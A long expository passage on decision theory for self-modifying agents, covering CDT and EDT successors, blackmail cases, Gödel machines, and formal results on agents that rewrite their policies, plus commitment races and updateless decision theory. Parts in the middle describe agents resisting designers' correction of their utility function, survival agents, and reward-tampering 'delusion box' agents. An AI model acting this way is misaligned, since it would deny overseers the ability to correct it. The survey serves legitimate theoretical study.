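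The agent wants the same things at both times, but as time passes, it treats more and more facts as beyond its influence. At time 1 it can foresee that this will make its later choices worse by its present standard, so CDT recommends keeping that standard. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t would make itself choose, from then on, whatever would have been best given what it could still affect at t. The result is usually called "Son of CDT". The rule also covers problems that nobody had thought of at t, so the agent does not need a separate promise for each one.

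Suppose one predictor examines a CDT agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and another predictor examines it on Wednesday. On Thursday the agent faces a pair of boxes from each predictor. Each pair has the usual $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other.

On Tuesday the agent chooses among four plans for its successor. Monday's predictor has finished, so the agent assigns the same probability q to Monday's opaque box being full under every plan. Wednesday's predictor will read whatever the agent writes, and we assume for simplicity that it never makes mistakes.

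| Monday's boxes | Wednesday's boxes | Value by CDT on Tuesday | Winnings if both predictors were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | Take both | $1,000,000q + $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,000,000q + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000q + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

CDT chooses to take both of Monday's boxes and one of Wednesday's. Whatever q is, this plan is worth $1,000 more than taking one box from each. If Monday's predictor was good enough to foresee the rewrite and its result, Monday's opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. Without the rewrite it would have left with $2,000, while an agent disposed from the start to take one box from each predictor would have left with $2,000,000, so the rewrite closes half the gap between them.

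The cut-off depends on causes, not strictly on dates. Monday's predictor might have copied the agent's code on Monday and then spent Wednesday calculating what the agent would turn itself into. That prediction comes after the rewrite, but the rewrite had no effect on it. Arbital's *Son of CDT* likewise concludes that the successor takes both boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and inferred from it how the successor would behave.

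A rewrite on Sunday would have made the agent take one box from each predictor, but on Tuesday it is too late to become that agent. The successor would not move the cut-off back to Sunday, because by its own standard that means giving up $1,000 for nothing. It would not move the cut-off forward to Thursday either, because it would then take both of Wednesday's boxes, and Wednesday's predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque one empty. According to Arbital, any further agents the successor creates will have the same cut-off.

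The agent has therefore replaced CDT only in part. The new rule covers everything the rewrite could affect, but the agent still chooses as CDT would on anything already settled by Tuesday. An outsider could pay the successor $1,001 to take one box from Monday's predictor as well, because by its own reckoning doing so loses only $1,000.

### A patch the agent would pay to avoid

The part of CDT that remains can lose an agent a lot of money. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If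 the agent can commit itself to refusing before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends doing so, and the researcher then does not release the virus.

In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher will use the old code to predict whether it does. According to CDT, the agent can no longer affect that prediction. If d is the probability that the virus is released, the agent expects to lose $150 million × d if it commits to refusing and $100 million × d if it doesn't, so it declines to commit. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of the attack would pay $49 million to avoid making the commitment. The researcher can foresee that the agent will remain willing to pay, so the researcher releases the virus and collects.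 An agent whose original code would have led it to commit loses nothing.

Rewriting itself earlier would not help, because the agent's original source code existed before the agent did anything. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a self-modifying CDT agent would not, by default, reach a satisfactory decision theory.

A causal decision theorist can answer as Rachel did. An agent that accepts the patch does no better against a researcher who has decided to attack. That agent started with code that researchers don't attack, and the CDT agent cannot now give itself that history. This answer is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that two copies of one agent, with the same values, will write different successors if one gets its chance on Sunday and the other on Tuesday. Each will think the other's successor wastes money.

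### Whether evidential decision theory has a successor

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is similarly unstable "for similar reasons", but they don't work out what it would turn itself into. Another of their cases gives an argument for this instability. A stock-trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

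An EDT agent that receives the message will pay, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent would expect to lose only $100 million, while refusing would be evidence of a scandal and a loss of $150 million.

Before any message arrives, EDT gives the opposite advice. An agent that would pay can expect to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse can expect to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. EDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses, even if that cost $99 million. After the message arrives, EDT no longer recommends this, because becoming an agent that refuses would then be evidence of the scandal.

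EDT thus has a successor too, but the cut-off depends on what the agent has learned, not on what it can still cause. An EDT agent that rewrites itself on Tuesday will write a successor that takes one box from Monday's predictor as well as from Wednesday's. Monday's box is already full or empty, but the agent has not seen inside, so its choice is still evidence about the contents. If the box had been transparent and the agent had looked inside on Monday evening, the successor would take both boxes. Arbital's explanation is that an EDT agent that has seen a full box and then finds itself taking both will infer only that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, not that the box is empty.

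EDT would also accept the patch against Retro Blackmail, as long as the agent regards its decision as evidence about what the researcher will predict. A self-rewriting EDT agent therefore keeps less of its old theory than a CDT agent does in cases where predictors work in secret. If the predictors publish their results before the agent rewrites itself, an EDT agent has the same trouble with them as a CDT agent.

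### Blaming the theory or the lack of a binding

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that losses of this sort may not be the theory's fault. One of their cases, which Meacham retells, involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve at shorter and shorter intervals, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

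Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So Eve gains by accepting the piece in front of her, whatever she does about the others. She reasons this way every time, accepts them all and ends with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not consider her inability to bind herself a defect in her rationality, writing that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

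Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle: a theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The 2004 paper suggests the principle without stating it, and one of its authors confirmed to Meacham that he had understood their position. The principle would be very convenient for agents that can rewrite themselves, because they can bind themselves, and Meacham shows that CDT and EDT are both self-recommending for such agents.

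But the principle doesn't treat the two theories equally. Arntzenius had devised a case in which EDT leaves people poorer. An agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while a CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

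An EDT agent that can bind itself will commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so by the Binding Principle its losses in the original case are not EDT's fault. That defense is unavailable to CDT when Newcomb's predictor acted before the agent was born, because she cannot bind herself early enough to affect the prediction. The principle therefore undermines Arntzenius's own reply to the complaint that one-boxers end up richer.

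Meacham rejects the principle altogether, comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In a well-known problem, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As soon as the man leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. Some philosophers replied that this instability disappears if he can choose by tossing a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. But the coin gives him an even chance of surviving, where before he had almost none. CDT's success in this different and much easier situation does not answer a complaint about the original one. Meacham argues that giving Eve the power to bind herself also changes her situation, so CDT's success there does not meet the original complaint either.

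He grants that a theory is not at fault for a loss that *no* theory could avoid without binding. Eve's loss isn't of that kind. What Meacham calls committal decision theory tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. It ranks comprehensive strategies by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here CS is a strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. To follow this theory, Eve works out at each offer which strategy would have looked good at the beginning, and declines the piece if she would stop under that strategy. She needs neither willpower nor an earlier vow to do this.

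This argument seems to answer the 2004 defence directly, since it needs only one rule that spares Eve her loss without giving her new powers. It doesn't establish that the rule is better overall. Under committal decision theory, the alcoholic should go to the bar, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even if she expects to drink. The theory's evidential version also requires an agent to take a single transparent box whatever she sees inside. Meacham accepts that these results are counterintuitive, and that some standard theory may still be the most plausible. He claims only that Eve's losses count against the standard theories.

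The causal version of committal decision theory still has a cut-off, but moves it back to the agent's beginning. Soares and Fallenstein consider a similar variant of CDT, which chooses a whole policy and then acts on it. This variant refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail case but still pays in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher works from the agent's original code. To refuse there, an agent has to treat its decision as fixing what every instance of its algorithm does, including the one the researcher is studying. A CDT agent would not adopt this rule for its own sake. But when the threatened damage is $150 million, adopting the rule costs at most $50 million by CDT's calculation, so a reward larger than that would persuade the agent to adopt it.

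## 2007 to 2020: mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves

Soares and Fallenstein worked out, one case at a time, what their CDT agent would write. Proving something about every rewrite an agent could make requires a model in which rewriting is an option at every step and has an expected utility like any other option. Several computer scientists had built such models by 2020. Their agents are idealised. Most can calculate exact expected utilities over an infinite future, and some can turn themselves into almost any program at any moment, which no physical machine could do.

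Some of the resulting theorems show that, under certain assumptions, a rational agent will never give up its goals. One of those assumptions is that nobody rewards agents for rewriting themselves, so the theorems don't rule out bribing an agent to give up its goals.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003; a version appeared in print in 2007) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the initial program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is typically the expected sum of the rewards the machine will receive over the rest of its life. It also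 accounts for the resources used in computing, including those used to search for proofs.

The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it immediately would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The utility of leaving the code alone includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine won't take a small improvement if waiting is worth more. The new program can replace everything, even the proof searcher. A machine that proved it would do better without the searcher would delete it, and might then have no means of rewriting itself again.

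This is the condition for accepting a switching price, with "the agent expects" replaced by "the machine can prove". It also covers rewrites that are useful only because somebody rewards them. If the axioms implied that an outsider would give a large enough reward for installing a worse program, and the searcher found the proof, the machine would install it. But the axioms probably don't settle how likely a stranger is to deliver a promised reward, and if they don't, the machine can prove nothing about the offer and stays as it is. It also stays as it is under a threat it can't reason about, even if giving in would be better.

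Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss some good rewrites. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. He thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. That conclusion seems hasty, since people often accept offers on good evidence without proving anything.

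### An action with two parts

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, dropped the requirement of proof and used a simpler model. At each step the agent uses the history of its actions and observations to choose a pair (a, π′), where a is an action in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and π′ is the policy it will run at the next step. The agent can keep its current policy by choosing it again. If it chooses a different policy, that policy chooses the next pair, so a single bad choice of π′ can spoil everything that follows.

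Apart from small differences in bookkeeping, Hibbard and his successors give a pair the value

Q(a, π′) = Σ P(o | h, a) × [u(h, a, o) + γ × V(π′ after h, a, o)]

where h is the history so far, o runs over the possible observations, and V is the value of letting π′ run from then on. The utility u of each step lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The total can therefore never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

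Learning doesn't count as rewriting in this model. A policy takes the whole history into account, so an agent that changes its opening after losing ten games of chess may have followed one policy throughout. This makes clear which changes count as altering oneself, a question that the rule against ever doing so left open.

Hibbard proved that an agent which always chooses the most valuable pair of action and next policy will keep its policy forever, along with its utility function and discount factor. Suppose that after some history it would do better by switching to another policy, π′. The action earns the same whichever policy follows it, so running π′ must be worth more than running the original policy later, after at least one possible observation. But the original policy also picks the most valuable pair at that point, and its options include the pair π′ would pick, so π′ can't be worth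 more.

The proof requires a constant discount factor, because an agent whose impatience varied over time might disagree with its later selves and want to restrain them. Hibbard also assumes that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain, and that the environment can't read or change the agent's program. Because of this last assumption, an outsider who promises a reward for a rewrite can't tell whether the agent has made it.

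### Judging the future by present values

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in the program through which it enters its moves. By typing the right command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum, 1, whatever happens on the board. The paper uses this example to show that the agent's reaction depends on how it values its future.

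Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns 0.6 a step by playing well. After the rewrite all moves would seem equally good to it. Suppose it would then play at random and earn 0.1 a step by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the rewrite as follows:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to play | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
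|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | in any way at all | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | well, as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | at random | 1 | 6 |

A hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It would type the command without a bribe and would give up as much as 4 for the chance. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, no policy has a higher value than always choosing the utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. They warn that the agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

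An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present values but predicts its later actions as if rewriting itself would not change them. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself, and may damage itself by accident. An agent tends to be ignorant if its designers assume that its actions cannot affect the agent itself, just as the man in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison cannot affect himself through the video game he is playing.

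The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it play at random and judges those games by its present values, so it does not use it. Everitt and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it ever adopts will choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function, whatever the agent observes.

To see why, suppose the agent chooses (a, π′), and π′ would choose badly after some observation. The agent could instead have chosen (a, π), taking the same action but keeping its original policy. Because the action is the same, each observation has the same probability and immediate utility in both cases. From the next step onwards, π does at least as well as π′ after every observation, and better after the one where π′ chooses badly. The model requires agents to give every observation a probability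 above zero, so (a, π) is worth more on average, and an agent choosing optimally would not have chosen (a, π′). The new policy must therefore choose well at the next step, and the same argument applies to the policy it chooses, and so on.

Hibbard's agent needed a rule for breaking ties. An ignorant agent with that rule would also keep its policy, so his result doesn't show whether an agent keeps its policy out of prudence or only by default. Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. According to a later correction, the equality holds with probability one rather than on every conceivable history, but this makes no difference as long as the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability.

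The theorem guarantees that the agent keeps its values and the quality of its choices, but not that it keeps the same way of making them. A realistic agent could replace its expected-utility calculations with a faster program, or even a long list of instructions, if the choices were equally good in every situation it might meet. Its decision procedure would then be quite different, though nobody had promised it a reward or threatened it with a penalty. The tiling theorems of the 2020s concern related properties.

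Everitt and colleagues also see drawbacks in an agent that keeps its values so reliably. It would resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong utility function. If they had meant the function to change as the agent learned what they wanted, the agent would want to rewrite itself to stop that learning.

### The assumption that rules out a bribe

The proof compared two pairs with the same action but different policies, and assumed that the agent would observe the same things after both. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption behind this *modification independence*. Under it, if two histories differ only in how the agent rewrote itself, the agent's utility function gives both the same utility, and its beliefs give each possible next observation the same probability after both.

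They have good reasons for assuming modification independence. It lets them show that designers don't need to build a dislike of rewriting into the utility function, which might also have stopped the agent from making harmless improvements to its speed. For beliefs, they describe the assumption as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But if someone pays an agent to rewrite itself, the agent is more likely to observe money arriving after the rewrite than without it. The mother who would buy her son lunch for becoming revolted by meat therefore violates the assumption, and so does anyone who punishes an agent for keeping its theory. A reward for moving a chess piece is still allowed, because the move is an action in the world.

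Newcomb's predictor also violates this assumption. Suppose two agents both take one box on Thursday, but only one of them had a policy of one-boxing when the predictor read their programs on Wednesday. They have acted identically in the world but will probably find different amounts in the box. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a CDT agent would rewrite itself before meeting the predictor.

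It takes only a modest payment to overturn the conclusion. Let γ be 0.9 again, and suppose the best the agent can do without a payment is 0.5 a step, which makes keeping its policy worth 5. The replacement earns 0.2 a step for ever, worth 2, so the switching price is 3. Now an outsider offers to raise the agent's utility to the maximum of 1 for n steps if it installs the replacement permanently. Accepting is worth

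10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 2 × 0.9ⁿ = 10 − 8 × 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 4.75 with four steps of payment, so the agent refuses, and 5.28 with five, so it accepts. It is still a realistic agent: it judges everything by its original utility function and correctly foresees that the new policy will do badly once the payments stop. The proof fails here because it assumes that the same action leads to the same observations, whereas this agent gets five steps of maximum utility only if it also installs the replacement.

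A threat would have to last longer. If the outsider can hold the agent's utility at 0 for as long as he likes, he must threaten to do so for nine steps unless it switches, because he can take away only 0.5 per step. A reward also has to come soon. If the payments start ten steps later than in the example, the agent will refuse to switch even if they continue forever, because discounting reduces their total value to 2.79.

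To get a lasting change, the outsider must also be able to read the agent's whole policy, including what it would do after he stops rewarding it. If he rewards any agent that runs the replacement for five steps, the agent will write a policy that runs it for five steps and then restores the original. That policy is worth 4.10 + 0.59 × 5 = 7.05 to the agent, compared with 5.28 for switching permanently.

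### When the environment can read and write the program

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the environment the access to the agent's program that Hibbard had excluded. The program is stored inside the environment and runs on an infinitely fast computer outside it. At each step the agent proposes the program it wants to run next, and the environment returns the program that will actually run, which may be different. An outsider in this world can inspect an agent before paying it. He may also be able to overwrite it without its consent, in which case he would not need to pay it.

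Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which receives utility 1 at each step if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They place it in an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this sufficiently likely, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the environment later became harmless. Someone could therefore control this agent by threatening to overwrite it, without having to do so.

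Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about an agent that maximises a reward signal. The agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its own observations, including the reward it observes. In the case they analyse, the environment may replace the agent with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same default action and sets its own reward to 0. The optimal agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. It can lose this reward only if it stops running its own program, so it behaves exactly like the survival agent. Offering it more reward is pointless because it already has the maximum, but the threat of overwriting it is powerful. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than full proofs, and this one depends on the agent having only one possible replacement.

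LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* offers an agent a higher reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a simpleton, which can only take some default action from then on. According to LessWrong, a utility maximiser accepts, which is right if the reward is certain. If the offer may be false, the agent has to weigh it like any other doubtful promise, because it could disable itself and get very little in return.

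*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, and which are therefore subject to its limits of time and space. It is hard to say what modification independence would mean for such an agent. Its program is part of the world, so a rewrite is a change in the world like any other, and there is no obvious way to remove the rewrites from a history and leave only the actions.

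### Small errors that grow

All these results are about agents that choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proved that an agent that chooses almost perfectly can lose everything by being able to rewrite itself, though Everitt and colleagues' theorem might suggest it would lose almost nothing. The paper kept Everitt and colleagues' model, including modification independence, so its agents go wrong without anyone offering them a reward for rewriting themselves.

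Suppose the agent's initial choice of an action and a policy is worth at most ε less than the best available. Tětek and colleagues show that by step t the policy it is then running may fall short of the original one, on average, by as much as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The loss δ at step t can't exceed ε/γ^(t−1) because it counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent makes its first choice, and that choice is within ε of the best. The other limit, 1/(1 − γ), is the most the agent can lose.

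With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the permitted loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps, from 0.01 at the start to roughly 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, and the full 10 from step 67 onward. Making the first choice a hundred times more accurate only delays this maximum until step 111. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and whose choices were within 0.01 of the best in every situation, would still be within 0.01 at step 111.

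This is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of the bound. It has a long series of policies, each of which installs the next. The early policies all act well, and from a certain step onwards they all act as badly as possible. The bad actions start so late that they reduce the value calculated at the first step by no more than ε, so an agent with that margin of error may begin the series.

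Other imperfections, on their own, cause only a limited loss, however long the agent runs. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. If its probabilities for observations are off by 0.01, it can lose more, about 1.65 by the paper's formula. The loss is also limited for an agent that discounts the future too steeply. Each of these agents chooses successors that are optimal by its slightly mistaken standards, so the mistakes stay the same size. If the agent also makes small errors in choosing, the exponential growth returns.

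Whether the growth matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the agent cares less about later steps, it loses at most ε as judged by its preferences at the start, so the growth matters little. But its designers may have introduced discounting only because planning for the distant future was too hard to compute. They would then care about step 67 as much as step 1, so the loss would matter to them. Tětek and colleagues also assume a fixed limit on the size of every error, and say that a model with random errors could behave quite differently.

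Because of discounting, even an agent that never errs will accept a change for the worse in return for a small payment if the change is delayed long enough. Suppose an outsider asks the agent whose switching price was 3 to install a policy that acts as before for fifty steps and then changes permanently to the worse one. The agent values that loss today at 3 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.015, which the outsider can cover with a small payment at the next step. If he waited fifty steps and asked then, he would have to pay the full 3. An agent whose choices may be off by as much as 0.02 might agree to the delayed change without any payment.

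## Since 2009: policies of refusing threats

A reward and a penalty of the same size count equally in the switching inequality. But, as Schelling pointed out, people gain little by threatening someone who won't respond to the threat. The inequality leaves this out because it assumes the threat has already been made.

Offers, like threats, depend on the expected response, since few people offer money to someone who is sure to turn it down. An agent known to give way attracts both, but it gains from the offers and loses from the threats, so it would prefer to attract only offers.

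### Counterfactual mugging

A CDT agent can protect itself by committing, before a threatener reads its code, to refuse threats. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does not need to commit in advance, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. Dai (2009) set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging as one of his examples.

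A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if he predicts that it would have paid the $10 after heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $10, because the agent now knows that no $100 is coming. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay could expect ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while one that would refuse could expect nothing. UDT therefore recommends paying. Paying is the better policy even with an imperfect predictor, as long as he is right more than 55% of the time.

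Dai presents the puzzle as a short computer program, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. In one branch, the program calls the agent's code for a decision. In the other, it calls the predictor to find out what that code would have decided. For each possible answer, the agent works out how both branches would run, and it gives the answer with the best average result, always counting the branch in which the coin landed the other way.

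The agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and balls are drawn without replacement. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is what ordinary updating recommends. The agent's answer after one series of draws doesn't affect its score after another, so it loses nothing by considering only the series it has seen. In counterfactual mugging, however, what the agent would do after heads determines what it receives after tails.

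Dai left open how an agent should work out what would happen if its code gave one answer instead of another. His agent also chose a response only to the input it had received, whereas a later version of UDT chooses a whole policy at once.

### A demand to rewrite

Suppose an outsider threatens an agent with a penalty of 100 unless it replaces its decision theory, and the agent would lose 30 by its present standards if it did so. After the threat is made, CDT and EDT both recommend replacing the theory, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. An agent using UDT instead compares the policy of complying with the policy of refusing, and has to consider how each affects the number of threats it receives.

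Suppose a fraction f of potential threateners would threaten an agent whatever its policy, and the rest would threaten it if and only if its policy is to comply. All of them carry out their threats if the agent refuses. For each potential threatener it meets, an agent that complies loses 30 and an agent that refuses loses 100f on average.

| Fraction who threaten regardless (f) | Average loss from complying | Average loss from refusing |
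|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 |

Refusing is better when f is below 0.3. In general, f has to be below the cost of complying divided by the penalty, so a penalty of 1,000 lowers the limit to 0.03. Raising the penalty can therefore still make an updateless agent give in, but only if the agent thinks enough people would threaten it regardless.

The responsive threateners must also be able to tell what the agent's policy is. If they mistake a refuser for a complier with probability e, the refuser's average loss rises to 100 × (f + (1 − f)e). When f is 0.1, refusing is better only if e is below about 22%. An agent gains nothing by refusing if threateners can't tell it apart from more compliant agents.

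An agent with a well-chosen policy of refusal will still sometimes lose the full 100, as Parfit's threat-ignorer lost his life. The agent would do better if it could recognise the people who threaten regardless of its policy and comply only with them. With f at 0.1, its average loss would fall from 10 to 3. But responsive threateners would then have a reason to become people who threaten regardless.

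### When the threatener commits first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in when that has better consequences. When two such agents meet, each gains by committing itself before the other does. For example, in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

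For Kokotajlo, "first" refers to what each party knows rather than to the order in which they act. If the outsider has committed to his threat and the agent learns of this while it is still undecided, the agent has to choose between losing 30 and losing 100. If the agent has committed to refusing and the outsider learns of this in time, he makes no threat. If each commits without knowing that the other has, the agent loses 100 and the outsider goes to the trouble of punishing it but gains nothing.

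UDT seems to win this race automatically, because it evaluates policies as if the agent had not yet learned anything about the outsider. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once. A real agent can't foresee all their consequences and has to decide how long to think before making them. The longer it thinks, the more likely it is to learn of somebody else's commitment before making its own.

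In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullies, but they use different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and neither can back down. He himself resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

A threatener who commits before knowing whom he will meet also takes a risk. Suppose he gains 40 if his target rewrites itself and loses 60 if he has to carry out the penalty. If a fraction r of targets refuse, his expected gain is 40(1 − r) − 60r, which is positive only when r is below 0.4. Widespread refusal can therefore discourage even this kind of threatener. The earlier calculation treated f as fixed, which is reasonable for one agent among many different ones. But if many agents reason alike, f may fall when they all refuse.

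In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent agent could avoid a commitment race by committing itself before simulating its opponent. It also argued that if the two sides' demands overlapped, limited punishments would keep the dispute from becoming a disaster. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

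Within days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who had bound himself irrevocably without knowing about the exception. This would spare the agent some fights and would not seem to attract more threats, since these opponents didn't know about the exception when they bound themselves. But opponents who bind themselves would then win after all. A commenter had argued that refusal still punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, even if the threatener can no longer change course. That works only if people can anticipate the refusal when they make that decision. The writer came to think that even simple threateners could anticipate it, because a complicated agent may decide by simple reasoning that they can imagine.

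Researchers have also looked for ways to make such collisions less harmful. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents might agree that whenever their old strategies would have led to a fight, they will instead divide the prize as the fight would have. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study versions that rely on promises whose fulfilment can be verified afterwards.

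Such agreements are attractive partly because they don't shift bargaining power. For the same reason, they would not save an agent from having to rewrite itself if its original strategy was to give in. DiGiovanni also warns that agents may lock themselves into incompatible commitments before they reach an agreement. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thought some common arguments for this were made too confidently.

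### A copy that turned up by chance

Refusal is useful only if the threatener's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and it isn't always clear what counts as depending on it. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function runs, including inside a predictor. FDT and UDT lead to the same choice in ordinary blackmail, but *Lucky Omega Problem*, another LessWrong post, describes a case in which they lead to different choices.

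A programmer writes an agent that maximises the programmer's utility and sends it to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its opponent, X, is drawn at random from all programs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ commands. The programmer receives the payoffs of one of Gauthier's players: 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, 3 if only X cooperates and 0 if only the agent does. The agent is told truthfully whether X's code is identical to its own, while X is told "yes" in any case. The agent is told "yes", although the odds against this were enormous.

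The agent may be either X or the player, which is the program that the programmer sent. *Lucky Omega Problem* calculates that cooperating raises the programmer's payoff by 2 if the agent is X and lowers it by 1 if the agent is the player. Cooperating therefore benefits the programmer on average if the probability that the agent is X exceeds one third. The post argues that the probability is far higher, because X always receives "yes" and the player hardly ever does. On this reasoning, even CDT recommends cooperating if the agent is uncertain which program it is. FDT also recommends cooperating, because the agent's choice determines what X does.

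UDT recommends defecting, because the programmer's choice of program has no influence on the draw, and whatever X turns out to be, a player that defects earns 1 more than one that cooperates. This calculation also holds under the theories that favour cooperation, and they too imply that the programmer would have done better to send a program that always defects. They differ from UDT on what the agent should do now that the programmer has sent it instead.

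The same disagreement can arise over a threat. Suppose an outsider draws a program at random. If that program would give in to a demand to rewrite itself, he makes the demand of the agent. By chance, he draws an exact copy of the agent. FDT recommends refusing, since the copy would then have refused too and the outsider would have made no threat. Under UDT, the outsider belongs to the fraction f because the agent's policy had no influence on his draw. Whichever program he draws, the agent loses at most 30 by complying and may lose 100 by refusing, so UDT recommends complying.

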